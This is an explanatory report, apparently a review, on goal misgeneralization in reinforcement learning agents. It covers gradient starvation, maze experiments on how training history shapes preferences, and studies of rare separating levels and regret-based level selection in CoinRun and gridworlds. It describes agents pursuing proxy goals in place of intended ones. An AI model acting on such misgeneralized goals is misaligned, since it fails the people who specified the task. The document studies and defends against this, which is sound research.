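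*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) uses two crescent-shaped groups of points to show how a network can learn one feature and neglect another. When no straight line could separate the groups, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only horizontal position, although its boundary passed very close to some points. Training for longer, changing the optimizer and adding standard regularizers did not restore the curved boundary.

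By their definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where s₁ is the strength of feature 1 and z₂* is the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. In other words, making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two linked features of unequal strength, in an idealized network so wide that its internal features barely change. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that they did not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

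The effect can be strong enough to make every run ignore the same feature. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues (not the group that studied CoinRun), each picture combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and combining several networks didn't change this. The 2026 paper also found that networks generally do learn the vehicle half if we treat their strongest internal components as their most important features. A network may therefore hold information about a feature that its predictions don't use.

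Something similar should happen in reinforcement learning. Early in training, reaching the goal earns more reward than the critic predicts, so PPO strengthens whatever helped the agent get there. Once the agent reaches the goal in nearly every episode, the critic predicts success and this strengthening falls towards zero on average. An agent that already recognizes a red cross by its shape would gain almost no reward by learning its colour as well. The penalty for each move still favours shorter routes, but not a second way of recognizing the goal. Brown and Young's experiments fit this account, though they measured behaviour and not gradients.

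### 298 agents with different histories

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. In their 8×8 mazes, each square is a wall with probability 0.2, and the generator discards mazes with unreachable squares. The 12 possible training goals were red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, a diamond, a plus or a ring.

They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on reward, for a total of 298.

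The tests added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. With four colours and six shapes there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, about 8.2 million episodes across all the agents.

To summarize these results, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score for each agent. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

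1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If one object leads another by 100 points, the agent has a 64% chance of choosing it over the other. With a lead of 400 points, the chance is 91%. Reaching neither object counts as another option with a score of zero, so an object the agent usually ignores gets a negative score.

Elo scores work only if an agent's choices are consistent with one another. If an agent chooses A over B two times in three, and B over C two times in three, the scores imply that it chooses A over C four times in five. The scores would not fit an agent that usually chose C over A. Brown and Young tested for consistency by fitting each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicting the rest. They left out near-ties and predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had therefore learned fairly coherent preferences, even about objects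 they had never seen. This accuracy measures consistency within an agent, not whether another agent with the same history would have the same preferences.

### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. After one stage of training without distractors, shape usually had more influence than colour. For example, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls are also black.

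Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. Across the two-stage agents, features from the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent that trained on another red object before the red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent that trained only on the red cross. Gradient starvation would predict this, because an agent that already seeks red objects will find the red cross without learning its shape. In some runs, reward didn't drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature the agent already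 pursued.

Training order mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if they came second in training. Brown and Young saw no strong order effect when the goals shared no features.

### Why an earlier maze favoured colour

Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to favour colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of test cases. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast.

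| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek's rebuilt maze | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | IMPALA design | IMPALA design | Smaller design with three convolutional layers |
| Picture, in pixels | 64×64 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
| Maze, in squares | 3×3 to 25×25 | 5×5 | 8×8 |
| Width of a square, in pixels | 2 or 3 in the largest mazes | About 13 | 16 |
| Are shapes visible? | Line often missing, gem sometimes missing | Yes | Yes, at low resolution |

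Visibility is the most likely explanation, since the original maze often hid or blurred the objects' shapes. Shape also seemed to matter more in the rebuilt maze, especially for the agents trained on white lines. But the networks, colours, shapes and training times also differed, and nobody has changed them one at a time.

There is no general rule that convolutional networks favour shape over colour. Brown and Young cite earlier findings that they tend to, but Scimeca and colleagues and Hermann and Lampinen found the opposite in networks of the same broad type. The preference also depends on which shapes are used. If Brown and Young had used only diamonds, they might well have concluded that colour outweighs shape.

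### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for every feature the object has and a 0 for every other colour and shape. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where S, the saliency matrix, is a ten-by-ten table of numbers. If the maze contains only that object, the agent reaches it with probability

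P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

With two objects, the probability of reaching object a first is e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)), where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The diagonal entries of S control how readily the agent learns to value each feature. The off-diagonal entries let training on one feature change how much the agent values another.

For a stage without a distractor, the method adjusts w by gradient ascent to increase

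J = P + τh(P).

Here h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the constant τ stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. (This τ has nothing to do with the trajectories in the agents-and-devices test.) The gradient is

∇J = (1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ.

The goal determines the direction of change, Sᵀφ, and the change stops when v reaches 1/τ. If w₀ holds the numbers at the start of a stage, then at the end

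w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

All the settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface, and training projects w onto it, meaning that it moves w to the nearest point on the surface. A second stage projects w onto another surface, changing w only as much as needed to give the new goal enough value, so preferences from the first stage can survive. If an old feature already gives the new goal nearly enough value, the bracket is close to zero and the agent learns little about the new feature. Training order matters because projecting onto the two surfaces in the opposite order generally leads to a different point.

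If w starts at zero, training on a goal φ gives another object φ′ a value of

(1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖².

The matrix SSᵀ therefore measures how similar two objects appear to the network. Its diagonal gives the strength of each feature: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and for plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. These figures fit the exception above, since red is stronger than diamonds but weaker than crosses. The entry for diamonds and circles is 1.3, so training on a diamond also makes circles more attractive. The entry for crosses and rings is −1.5, so training on one makes the other less attractive.

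All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted constants: the 55 entries of S that can differ from zero, τ, and a common starting value for w. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a trained goal a value of 1.43 and a probability of 81%. w starts at −0.372, so the simulated agents begin with a slight tendency to ignore objects.

The table gives the value of each feature after three training histories, calculated by putting these constants into the projection formula. It shows how large the effect of training order can be.

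| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

In the first two rows, the values of red and cross add up to 1.43, as they must after training on a red cross. Nearly all of that value comes from red if the agent has already trained on a red diamond; otherwise, all of it has to come from the cross.

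The formulas also use these values to predict behaviour. An agent trained only on a red cross and tested with a black cross and a red ring has a predicted 62% chance of reaching the black cross first, an 8% chance of reaching the red ring first and a 30% chance of reaching neither.

### How much the history predicts

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler versions of it. They measured error as the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted the constants to single-stage agents only and then predicted the two-stage agents' choices.

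| Method | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last training stage alone is a poor predictor of what an agent learns, which confirms that earlier goals matter. The order of the goals matters much less overall, since ignoring it barely increases the error across all agents, but it can change individual agents considerably. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

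The full method was almost as accurate for agents held out of the fitting, with an error of 0.153. It uses only the training history, so it couldn't have predicted those agents this well if seeds largely determined preferences. One weakness of this test is that the 96 two-stage agents without distractors were copied from only 12 first-stage agents. An accident in one first-stage run could carry over to eight two-stage agents, spread across the fitting and held-out groups.

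The experiment can't show what share of seeds learn a proxy because it used only one seed for each history. If one agent prefers crosses to red objects, up to 95% of seeds could still produce something else, at 95% confidence. Symmetries between histories make only the average strengths more believable. For example, red and blue should be interchangeable because each occupies a single colour channel, and their fitted strengths are close.

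Fitting scores directly to each agent's choices, without using its history, reduces the error to 0.092. The remaining gap of about 0.06 must come from some combination of seed effects and flaws in the method, which only repeated runs could separate.

### An illustration with two features

The calculation below shows how salience and chance might combine to produce a proxy share. It is this report's extension of Brown and Young's model, not a result from their paper.

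Suppose an agent recognizes its goal by two features with saliences s₁ and s₂. It gives them weights w₁ and w₂, and the goal's total value is s₁w₁ + s₂w₂. The starting weights, a and b, vary from seed to seed and come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Training increases the total value until it reaches V. We want to know how often feature 1 ends up contributing more than feature 2.

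Gradient ascent changes the two weights in proportion to their saliences, so they end at w₁ = a + ks₁ and w₂ = b + ks₂ for some number k. The total value must equal V, which gives

k = (V − s₁a − s₂b) / (s₁² + s₂²).

Substituting k into the difference between the two contributions gives

s₁w₁ − s₂w₂ = [V(s₁² − s₂²) + 2s₁s₂(s₂a − s₁b)] / (s₁² + s₂²).

The first term in the square brackets depends only on the recipe. The second depends on the seed and has a standard deviation of 2s₁s₂σ√(s₁² + s₂²). The share of runs that value feature 1 more is therefore

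Φ( V(s₁² − s₂²) / (2s₁s₂σ√(s₁² + s₂²)) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If feature 1 is the proxy, this is the proxy share under a simple rule that assigns every agent to the feature it values more. The table uses V = 1 and s₂ = 1.

| s₁ | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 74% | 63% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 88% | 72% |
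| 2 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 80% |

When the two features are equally salient, runs split evenly between them, whatever the spread of starting weights. With a spread of σ = 0.2, doubling the salience of feature 1 makes 95% of runs favour it, but the chance that ten runs would all do so is only 62%.

Chance can overcome a small difference in salience. In one run, s₁ = 1.1 and s₂ = 1, and the starting weights are −0.2 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 2. Training adds 0.51 to the first weight and 0.46 to the second. Although the more salient feature gains more, after training it contributes only 0.34 of the total value, against 0.66 for the other.

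Further training wouldn't reverse this. Training leaves s₂w₁ − s₁w₂ unchanged, because both terms change by ks₁s₂ and the changes cancel. Reward depends only on the total value, so it provides no gradient in the direction that would alter this difference. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) calls such directions a "frozen subspace" and shows that the starting weights there can affect a linear network however long it trains.

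Brown and Young's fitted strengths correspond to squared saliences, so the ratio of shape salience to colour salience is about 1.4 for a red cross, and the ratio of colour salience to shape salience is about 1.1 for a red diamond. Seeds should therefore disagree more often about red diamonds than about red crosses, which can be tested. The size of the difference depends on σ, which can't be estimated from one seed per history.

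The illustration leaves out several things that could change the shares considerably, including weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Weight decay would gradually shrink the initial difference to nothing, so after enough training every run would favour the more salient feature, even at s₁ = 1.1. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a related result for linear regression, where a small penalty of this kind leads to the same solution from any starting weights.

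The optimizer can also weaken the effects of the starting point. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different overall sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the size, although all the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. With Adam, which PPO programs commonly use, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. The accuracies are averages over ten seeds at each size, so they show that Adam weakens the effect of size, but not that it makes individual seeds agree.

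The illustration also leaves out things that would make runs differ more. Only its starting weights are random, whereas a real run also has random levels and actions, which could have the same effect as a larger σ. Its saliences are fixed, but in a deep network they can grow as the network learns, so a small early lead might become a large one.

The illustration is also linear, and Hermann and colleagues found little bias towards more available features in linear networks. But their two features sometimes disagreed, so training could correct how much the network relied on each. In the illustration, the features always appear together, as they do when no training level separates the goals.

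Finally, the formula counts an agent as preferring feature 1 even if it values that feature only slightly more. With equal saliences and σ = 0.2, about 28% of runs end with contributions within 0.1 of each other. A behavioural test would probably classify many of those agents as having no clear preference.

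## How the mix of training levels changes the outcome

When no training level separates the intended goal from the proxy, salience and chance determine which one an agent learns. Adding levels in which pursuing the proxy reduces reward can change which goal it learns, and in some games the effect is large even when these levels make up only 1 or 2% of the mix.

Varied levels give evidence against a proxy goal only if some of them separate it from the intended goal. In the red-door game, a single maze with the door far from the exit would provide some evidence against seeking the door, while millions of extra mazes with the door at the exit would only improve agents' route-finding. Varied levels in CoinRun did not stop agents from running past the coin, and Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

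### Random coins and a growing cheese region

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0 to 20%. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels missed the coin much less often in the tests than agents trained without it, and higher percentages reduced misses further.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels only weakly penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy goal. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested failed to get a randomly placed coin in about 41% of levels, so a similar agent trained on the 2% mix would miss the coin in about 0.8% of its training episodes. Its average reward would be less than 1% below the maximum, yet this was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

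The length of episodes with a missed coin might help explain this. Suppose an ordinary episode lasts 100 steps, but an agent that misses the coin stands at the end wall until step 1,000. The 0.8% of episodes with a missed coin would then take up about 7% of all training steps, which would give the agent many chances to turn back and find the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues don't say how many agents they trained at each percentage, and they report how often the agents failed, not the results for each seed. We therefore can't tell whether all the agents trained at 2% had mostly learned to seek the coin or a few still ran right.

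Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with the cheese in a square region at the top right, varying the region's size from 1 to 16, and tested them with the cheese anywhere. Test reward rose as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner stops being a perfect proxy as soon as the region is larger than one square.

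This result is less surprising if we consider a second proxy. With a 5×5 region, an agent that walks to the exact corner and stops will often miss the cheese, but an agent that walks towards the corner and picks up any cheese nearby will almost never miss it. The training levels therefore separate the first proxy from the intended goal but hardly separate the second, so α can be high for the first and close to zero for the second. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied, trained with a 5×5 region, fits the second description fairly well, because it was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was near the corner.

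### Three gridworlds with a controlled mix

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller proportions of separating levels than the CoinRun experiment did. Each of their three gridworlds has one generator for ordinary levels, where pursuing the proxy loses little or no reward, and another that produces mostly separating levels. They set α by choosing how often training draws from the second generator. The mazes have 13×13 squares inside a border, each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

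In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse gets a reward of +1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in ordinary levels and can be anywhere in separating levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square in ordinary levels and are placed independently in separating levels. Only the cheese gives a reward, but touching either object ends the episode. In Keys and Chests, the agent gets +1 for each chest it opens. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

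The researchers tried values of α from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. They first used domain randomization, which trains agents on fresh levels drawn from a fixed mix, with much the same network and algorithm as in CoinRun. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the second generator.

| Game | Training steps | Seeds per recipe | α needed for good results with a fixed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
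| Cheese in the Corner | 200 million | 8 | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 200 million | 3 | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 400 million | 5 | About 10% |

Below these thresholds, average reward in the separating levels fell. The agents still did well in ordinary levels, and in the separating levels they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried surplus keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to goal misgeneralization rather than a general loss of competence.

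The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of levels. Each training cycle uses 256 copies of the game for 128 steps. If each copy gets one new level per cycle, a run of 200 million steps uses about 1.6 million levels.

| α | Separating levels in a whole run | Cycles with no separating level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | About 16 | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | About 1,600 | 77% |
| 1% | About 16,000 | 8% |
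| 10% | About 160,000 | Almost none |

An agent in Cheese in the Corner can train on thousands of levels where going to the corner fails and still go to the corner. At α = 0.1%, most weight updates use none of these levels, and the rest use mostly levels where going to the corner is correct.

### A small loss that training can tolerate

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a policy can still pursue a proxy goal after training. Real training doesn't find the best policy, so they assume it might stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. Scores range from 0 to 1, and separating levels make up a fraction α of the mix.

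A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly does as well as the best policy in ordinary levels, by definition. It can lose at most 1 in each separating level, so its average training score satisfies

V(proxy policy) ≥ V(best policy) − α.

If α ≤ ε, the proxy policy is within the tolerance, and training could stop there.

Suppose 1% of training levels separate the proxy goal from the intended goal (α = 1%), and the best policy averages 0.95 in both separating and ordinary levels. A proxy policy that scores 0.95 in ordinary levels and 0 in separating ones averages 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 in training. That is only 0.0095 below the best policy, so training can still produce the proxy policy if a shortfall of 0.01 is acceptable. In a new setting where every level separates the goals, the proxy policy scores 0 instead of 0.95.

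More generally, suppose a fraction β of the levels in the new setting are separating levels, and in each of them some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the best score. If α ≤ ε, then by Theorem 1 at least one policy is acceptable in training, optimal for the proxy in the new setting, and more than βC below the best score there.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show how often training finds it. Many other policies also meet the tolerance, including the one the designer wants. Two recipes with the same α and ε could therefore have proxy shares of 0% and 100%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they describe what is possible and do not model the inductive biases that make one policy more likely than another.

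The theorem also doesn't guarantee success when α is larger than ε. With an α of 10% and a tolerance ε of 0.01, an agent could still pursue the proxy in one out of ten separating levels, because it would lose at most 0.01 on average. For example, it might ignore cheese in one part of the maze and seek it everywhere else.

### Why the thresholds differ

It isn't clear why Cheese in the Corner needs about ten times as many separating levels as Cheese on a Dish. One possible reason is that its ordinary levels always put the cheese in the top-left corner, so an agent doesn't need to learn how to reach the rest of the maze. It then has to learn that from the separating levels, as well as learning to seek the cheese. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and the dish can be anywhere, so an agent already learns to find routes throughout the maze from ordinary levels.

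An agent that walks competently to the corner may be unable to reach cheese elsewhere, which would be a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition. Some of the low scores in Cheese in the Corner could therefore reflect a missing skill as well as a wrong goal. Testing whether the agents can learn to reach other squares with very little extra training would help distinguish the two.

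The proxy's salience also affects how often agents learn it. The agent receives its observation as a stack of grids, or channels, and the main version of Cheese on a Dish shows the dish in six identical channels and the cheese in only one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra channels to favour the proxy. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of dish channels from 1 to 24, using three seeds per setting and values of α from 0.03% to 1%. With one dish channel, agents were somewhat robust even at small α, but with more channels, ordinary training became much more likely to produce the proxy. Theorem 1 applies equally to all these versions, so it is of little use for predicting how often agents learn the proxy.

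With one dish channel and α = 0, agents should be as likely to learn to seek the dish as the cheese. The two objects always appear together, in one channel each, and nothing in the observation or the reward distinguishes them. If the network's random starting weights treat all channels alike, swapping the two channels turns any run that learns to seek the dish into an equally probable run that learns to seek the cheese. Each goal's share could be less than half, because many agents might use both channels and have no clear preference. The experiment with different numbers of channels didn't include α = 0, so this prediction is untested.

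More training can partly make up for a low α. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish beyond 200 million steps, agents at α = 0.1% gradually stopped pursuing the dish. This fits the theorem if longer training reduces the shortfall that the theorem allows. Extra training helped less at lower values of α, where agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the methods described below.

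The researchers also ran an experiment in which the separating levels had the cheese in a region near the corner instead of anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training scored poorly whatever the size of the region. However, α was at most 1%, and ordinary training also fails at those values when the cheese can be anywhere, so the result doesn't show whether nearby cheese is less useful than distant cheese. Three of the four values of α also had only one seed.

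### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who knows which levels separate the goals can simply add more of them. Often nobody knows what the proxy is, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose selecting levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own score. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the average score and the maximum is over all policies π′.

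A mouse that always goes to the top-left corner and stays there has close to zero regret when the cheese is in that corner. When the cheese is ten steps away in another direction, the best possible score is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99, because the game discounts reward by 0.1% per step. The mouse scores 0, so its regret is the difference, about 0.99. If walls make the cheese unreachable, the best possible score is also 0, and so is the regret. Levels with high regret are therefore ones that the agent fails but could have solved.

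The minimax regret objective is to find a policy whose regret is as small as possible on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)],

where Λ is any mix of the available levels. In practice, training alternates between an adversary, a program that searches for levels with high regret, and an agent that learns from them. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary should supply more levels with cheese there until ignoring it becomes costly.

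Theorem 2 covers every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Every policy the theorem covers then has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it meets after training. With ε = 0.01, the theorem doesn't cover the mouse in the example, because its regret reaches 0.99 in a single level.

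This guarantee doesn't depend on α, and it holds for every policy that meets the objective, whereas Theorem 1 only shows that a bad policy exists. If every run of a recipe came within 0.01 of the minimum, the proxy share would be zero for any proxy that puts a policy more than 0.01 above the minimum. The theorem behind this guarantee doesn't show that a real training program will get that close.

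It also requires that the adversary have access to separating levels and that the reward be correct in them. If the adversary in the red-door game could never move the door away from the exit, it would find no levels where seeking the door leads to regret. If the designer had never considered what to reward in mazes where the door and the exit are apart, the reward in those mazes might be wrong.

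The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy can be optimal in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once the agent's regret in every level is no higher than this unavoidable amount, the adversary will supply only levels in which the agent can't improve. The agent may then stop learning even though it could still do better in other levels. The three gridworlds avoid this problem because the agent sees the whole level.

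Simply choosing the levels with the lowest scores doesn't work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in two of the games, and the agents failed even in ordinary levels. For most values of α, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored in Cheese in the Corner were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. An agent can't learn anything about its goal from levels where it never receives a reward.

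### Replaying and editing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that approximate minimax regret. The first, robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥), stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. In some cycles, it draws new levels from the fixed mix and estimates the agent's regret in them without training on them. In others, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. A rare separating level can stay in the store while its estimated regret is high, so the agent can train on it repeatedly.

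The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it has just used for training. In the main experiments, it makes 12 random changes to a level, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In Cheese in the Corner, it never moves the cheese, so an edited copy of a separating level still has its cheese away from the corner. ACCEL can therefore turn one separating level into many similar ones, whereas PLR⊥ gets new ones only from the generator.

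Both methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible score in a level. The researchers tried two ways of getting that score. The practical one takes the highest score that any version of the agent has achieved in that level so far. The ideal one, which they call an oracle, calculates the best score exactly from the maze's layout. An oracle is feasible in a small gridworld but would rarely be available elsewhere.

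Both methods usually trained on a much higher proportion of separating levels than the original mix contained, and they prevented goal misgeneralization at values of α where ordinary training did not. In Cheese in the Corner, every version prevented it at α = 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL with the oracle was the most reliable and was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, including 0.001%. PLR⊥ with the practical estimate was generally the least robust of the four combinations.

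At α = 0.001%, ACCEL would draw only about 16 separating levels in a run of 200 million steps, on the same assumption of one new level per copy of the game. The first would arrive after about 6% of the run on average, but in one run out of twenty it would take more than 19%. The seed would therefore noticeably affect how early ACCEL could start copying useful levels. At α = 1%, the number of separating levels in a run would vary by less than 1%, which could hardly explain why one seed learned the proxy and another didn't. Differences in starting weights, in the agent's early actions or in which particular levels came first would be more plausible explanations.

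When α is zero, PLR⊥ has no separating levels to find, and the standard version of ACCEL can't create any. The researchers tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests. It filled its store with separating levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. In another version, edits that could move the cheese put it back in the corner with probability 1 − α. This version did worse than the standard one because it tended to turn copies of separating levels back into ordinary ones.

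The success at α = 0 depends on an editor that can break the correlation between the goal and its proxy, though the editor's designer doesn't have to identify the proxy in advance. In the red-door game, an editor that moved every object independently would break the correlation, but one that always moved the door and exit together would not.

### A failure in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training on a fixed mix, probably because the best score so far is a poor estimate of the best possible score when success is rare.

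The agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, because ordinary levels have three keys and separating levels have three chests. But three chests among ten keys are much harder to find by chance than ten chests. Suppose that in an ordinary level the agent opens two chests on average and once opened all three. Ignoring the discount, the practical estimate of its regret is 3 − 2 = 1. In a separating level, the agent spends its time collecting keys, opens one chest on average and has never opened more. The estimate is then 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary would therefore keep the ordinary level and discard the separating level, even though training on the separating level could have corrected the agent.

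With the practical estimate, neither PLR⊥ nor ACCEL selected separating levels disproportionately often in this game. ACCEL did worse, apparently because it has more freedom to edit levels, so poor estimates could do more harm. With the oracle, ACCEL selected separating levels and remained robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best possible score, or using a critic's predictions.

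### What a halfway average can hide

All these thresholds come from average scores. For each recipe, Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the mean over three, five or eight seeds, with a band of one standard error. A mean halfway up the scale could come from agents that each succeed in half of the levels, or from some that always succeed and others that never do. Pooled preference rates have the same ambiguity.

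The table shows four ways eight agents could average 0.5, assuming that 1 means an agent finds the cheese in every separating level and 0 means it never does.

| Scores of the eight agents | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed in half of the levels | 0.5 | About 0.01 |
| Evenly spread from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Four at 0.1 and four at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Four at 0 and four at 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

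In the first row, the small standard error comes only from testing each agent on a limited number of levels. If the agents go to the corner whenever they miss the cheese, none of them has a clear preference and the proxy share is zero. In the last row, the proxy share is 50%. The width of the band can help distinguish the two cases, because multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of seeds gives the standard deviation between agents, which can be near 0.5 only if most of them are close to 0 or 1.

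With only three seeds, as in Cheese on a Dish, there are fewer ways to explain a mean score. If every agent scored exactly 0 or 1, the mean could only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a mean of 0.5 would require at least one agent to score in between. Real scores are less clear-cut. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of test levels are impossible to solve, so even a perfect agent would score only about 0.93, and an agent heading for the corner will collect some cheese by accident.

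The two readings also imply different effects of α on the proxy share. Suppose the mean rises from 0.25 at α = 1% to 0.63 at 3% and 1 at 10%. The third column below shows the proxy share if each agent always seeks either the cheese or the corner. The last column shows it if all agents behave alike and go to the corner whenever they miss the cheese, with an agent counted as pursuing the proxy if it goes to the corner in more than half of the levels.

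| α | Mean score | Proxy share if agents differ | Proxy share if agents are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 75% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.63 | 37% | 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The same curve thus fits either a gradual decline in the share of seeds that learn the proxy or a sudden drop from 100% to zero. If agents differ, each seed might switch abruptly at its own threshold, and the average would still rise smoothly. If agents are alike, the average shows how each one changes, and the share would drop all at once.

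This distinction determines whether retraining with new seeds can avoid the proxy. If half the seeds learn the intended goal, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one agent that does, and a test on separating levels would identify it. If every seed produces an agent that fails in half of the levels, retraining won't help. But a designer who has separating levels could also train on some of them, which would probably be a better use of computing time.

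### Maps of where the cheese is found

The best evidence on individual agents comes from a set of maps for Cheese in the Corner. For each recipe, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the agent from the first of the eight seeds in a single maze layout, with the mouse always starting in the same square. They put the cheese in each of 122 possible squares in turn and coloured each square by the agent's average score.

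As α rose, or as the training method became more advanced, the agents found the cheese in more of these squares. Some still had blind spots, positions where they failed despite succeeding elsewhere. So at least some agents generalize in only part of the maze, as in the first reading of a halfway average. Training can still produce an agent with a blind spot when α is larger than ε, because failing in a few positions barely lowers its training reward.

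Each recipe has only one map, so the maps can't show how much of the average comes from partial success. The second seed might have produced a pure corner-seeker or an agent with blind spots in different places. The recipes also used separate training runs, so differences between the maps could partly reflect chance. Each map uses a single layout, so a failure in one square might come from a difficult route rather than a general tendency to ignore cheese there.

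An agent that sought only the corner would still have some successful squares on its map, since a route of 12 squares would cover about 10% of the 122 positions. Reaching the corner also doesn't prove that an agent ignored the cheese, because the episode doesn't end there and the agent could go on to fetch the cheese. With a discount of 0.1% per step, a 30-step detour would reduce its score by only about 3%. To classify an agent, we would need to know where it went first and whether it then left the corner to look for the cheese.

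The main experiments comprised 880 runs across eleven values of α and five training methods in each game, but no recipe had more than eight runs. If all eight agents from a recipe pursued the intended goal, up to 31% of seeds could still learn something else, at 95% confidence. If four of the eight pursued the proxy, the 95% interval for the proxy share would run from about 16% to 84%. The experiments are good evidence that separating levels improve average behaviour, but they have too few runs per recipe to show at which value of α the proxy share falls below a threshold such as 5%.

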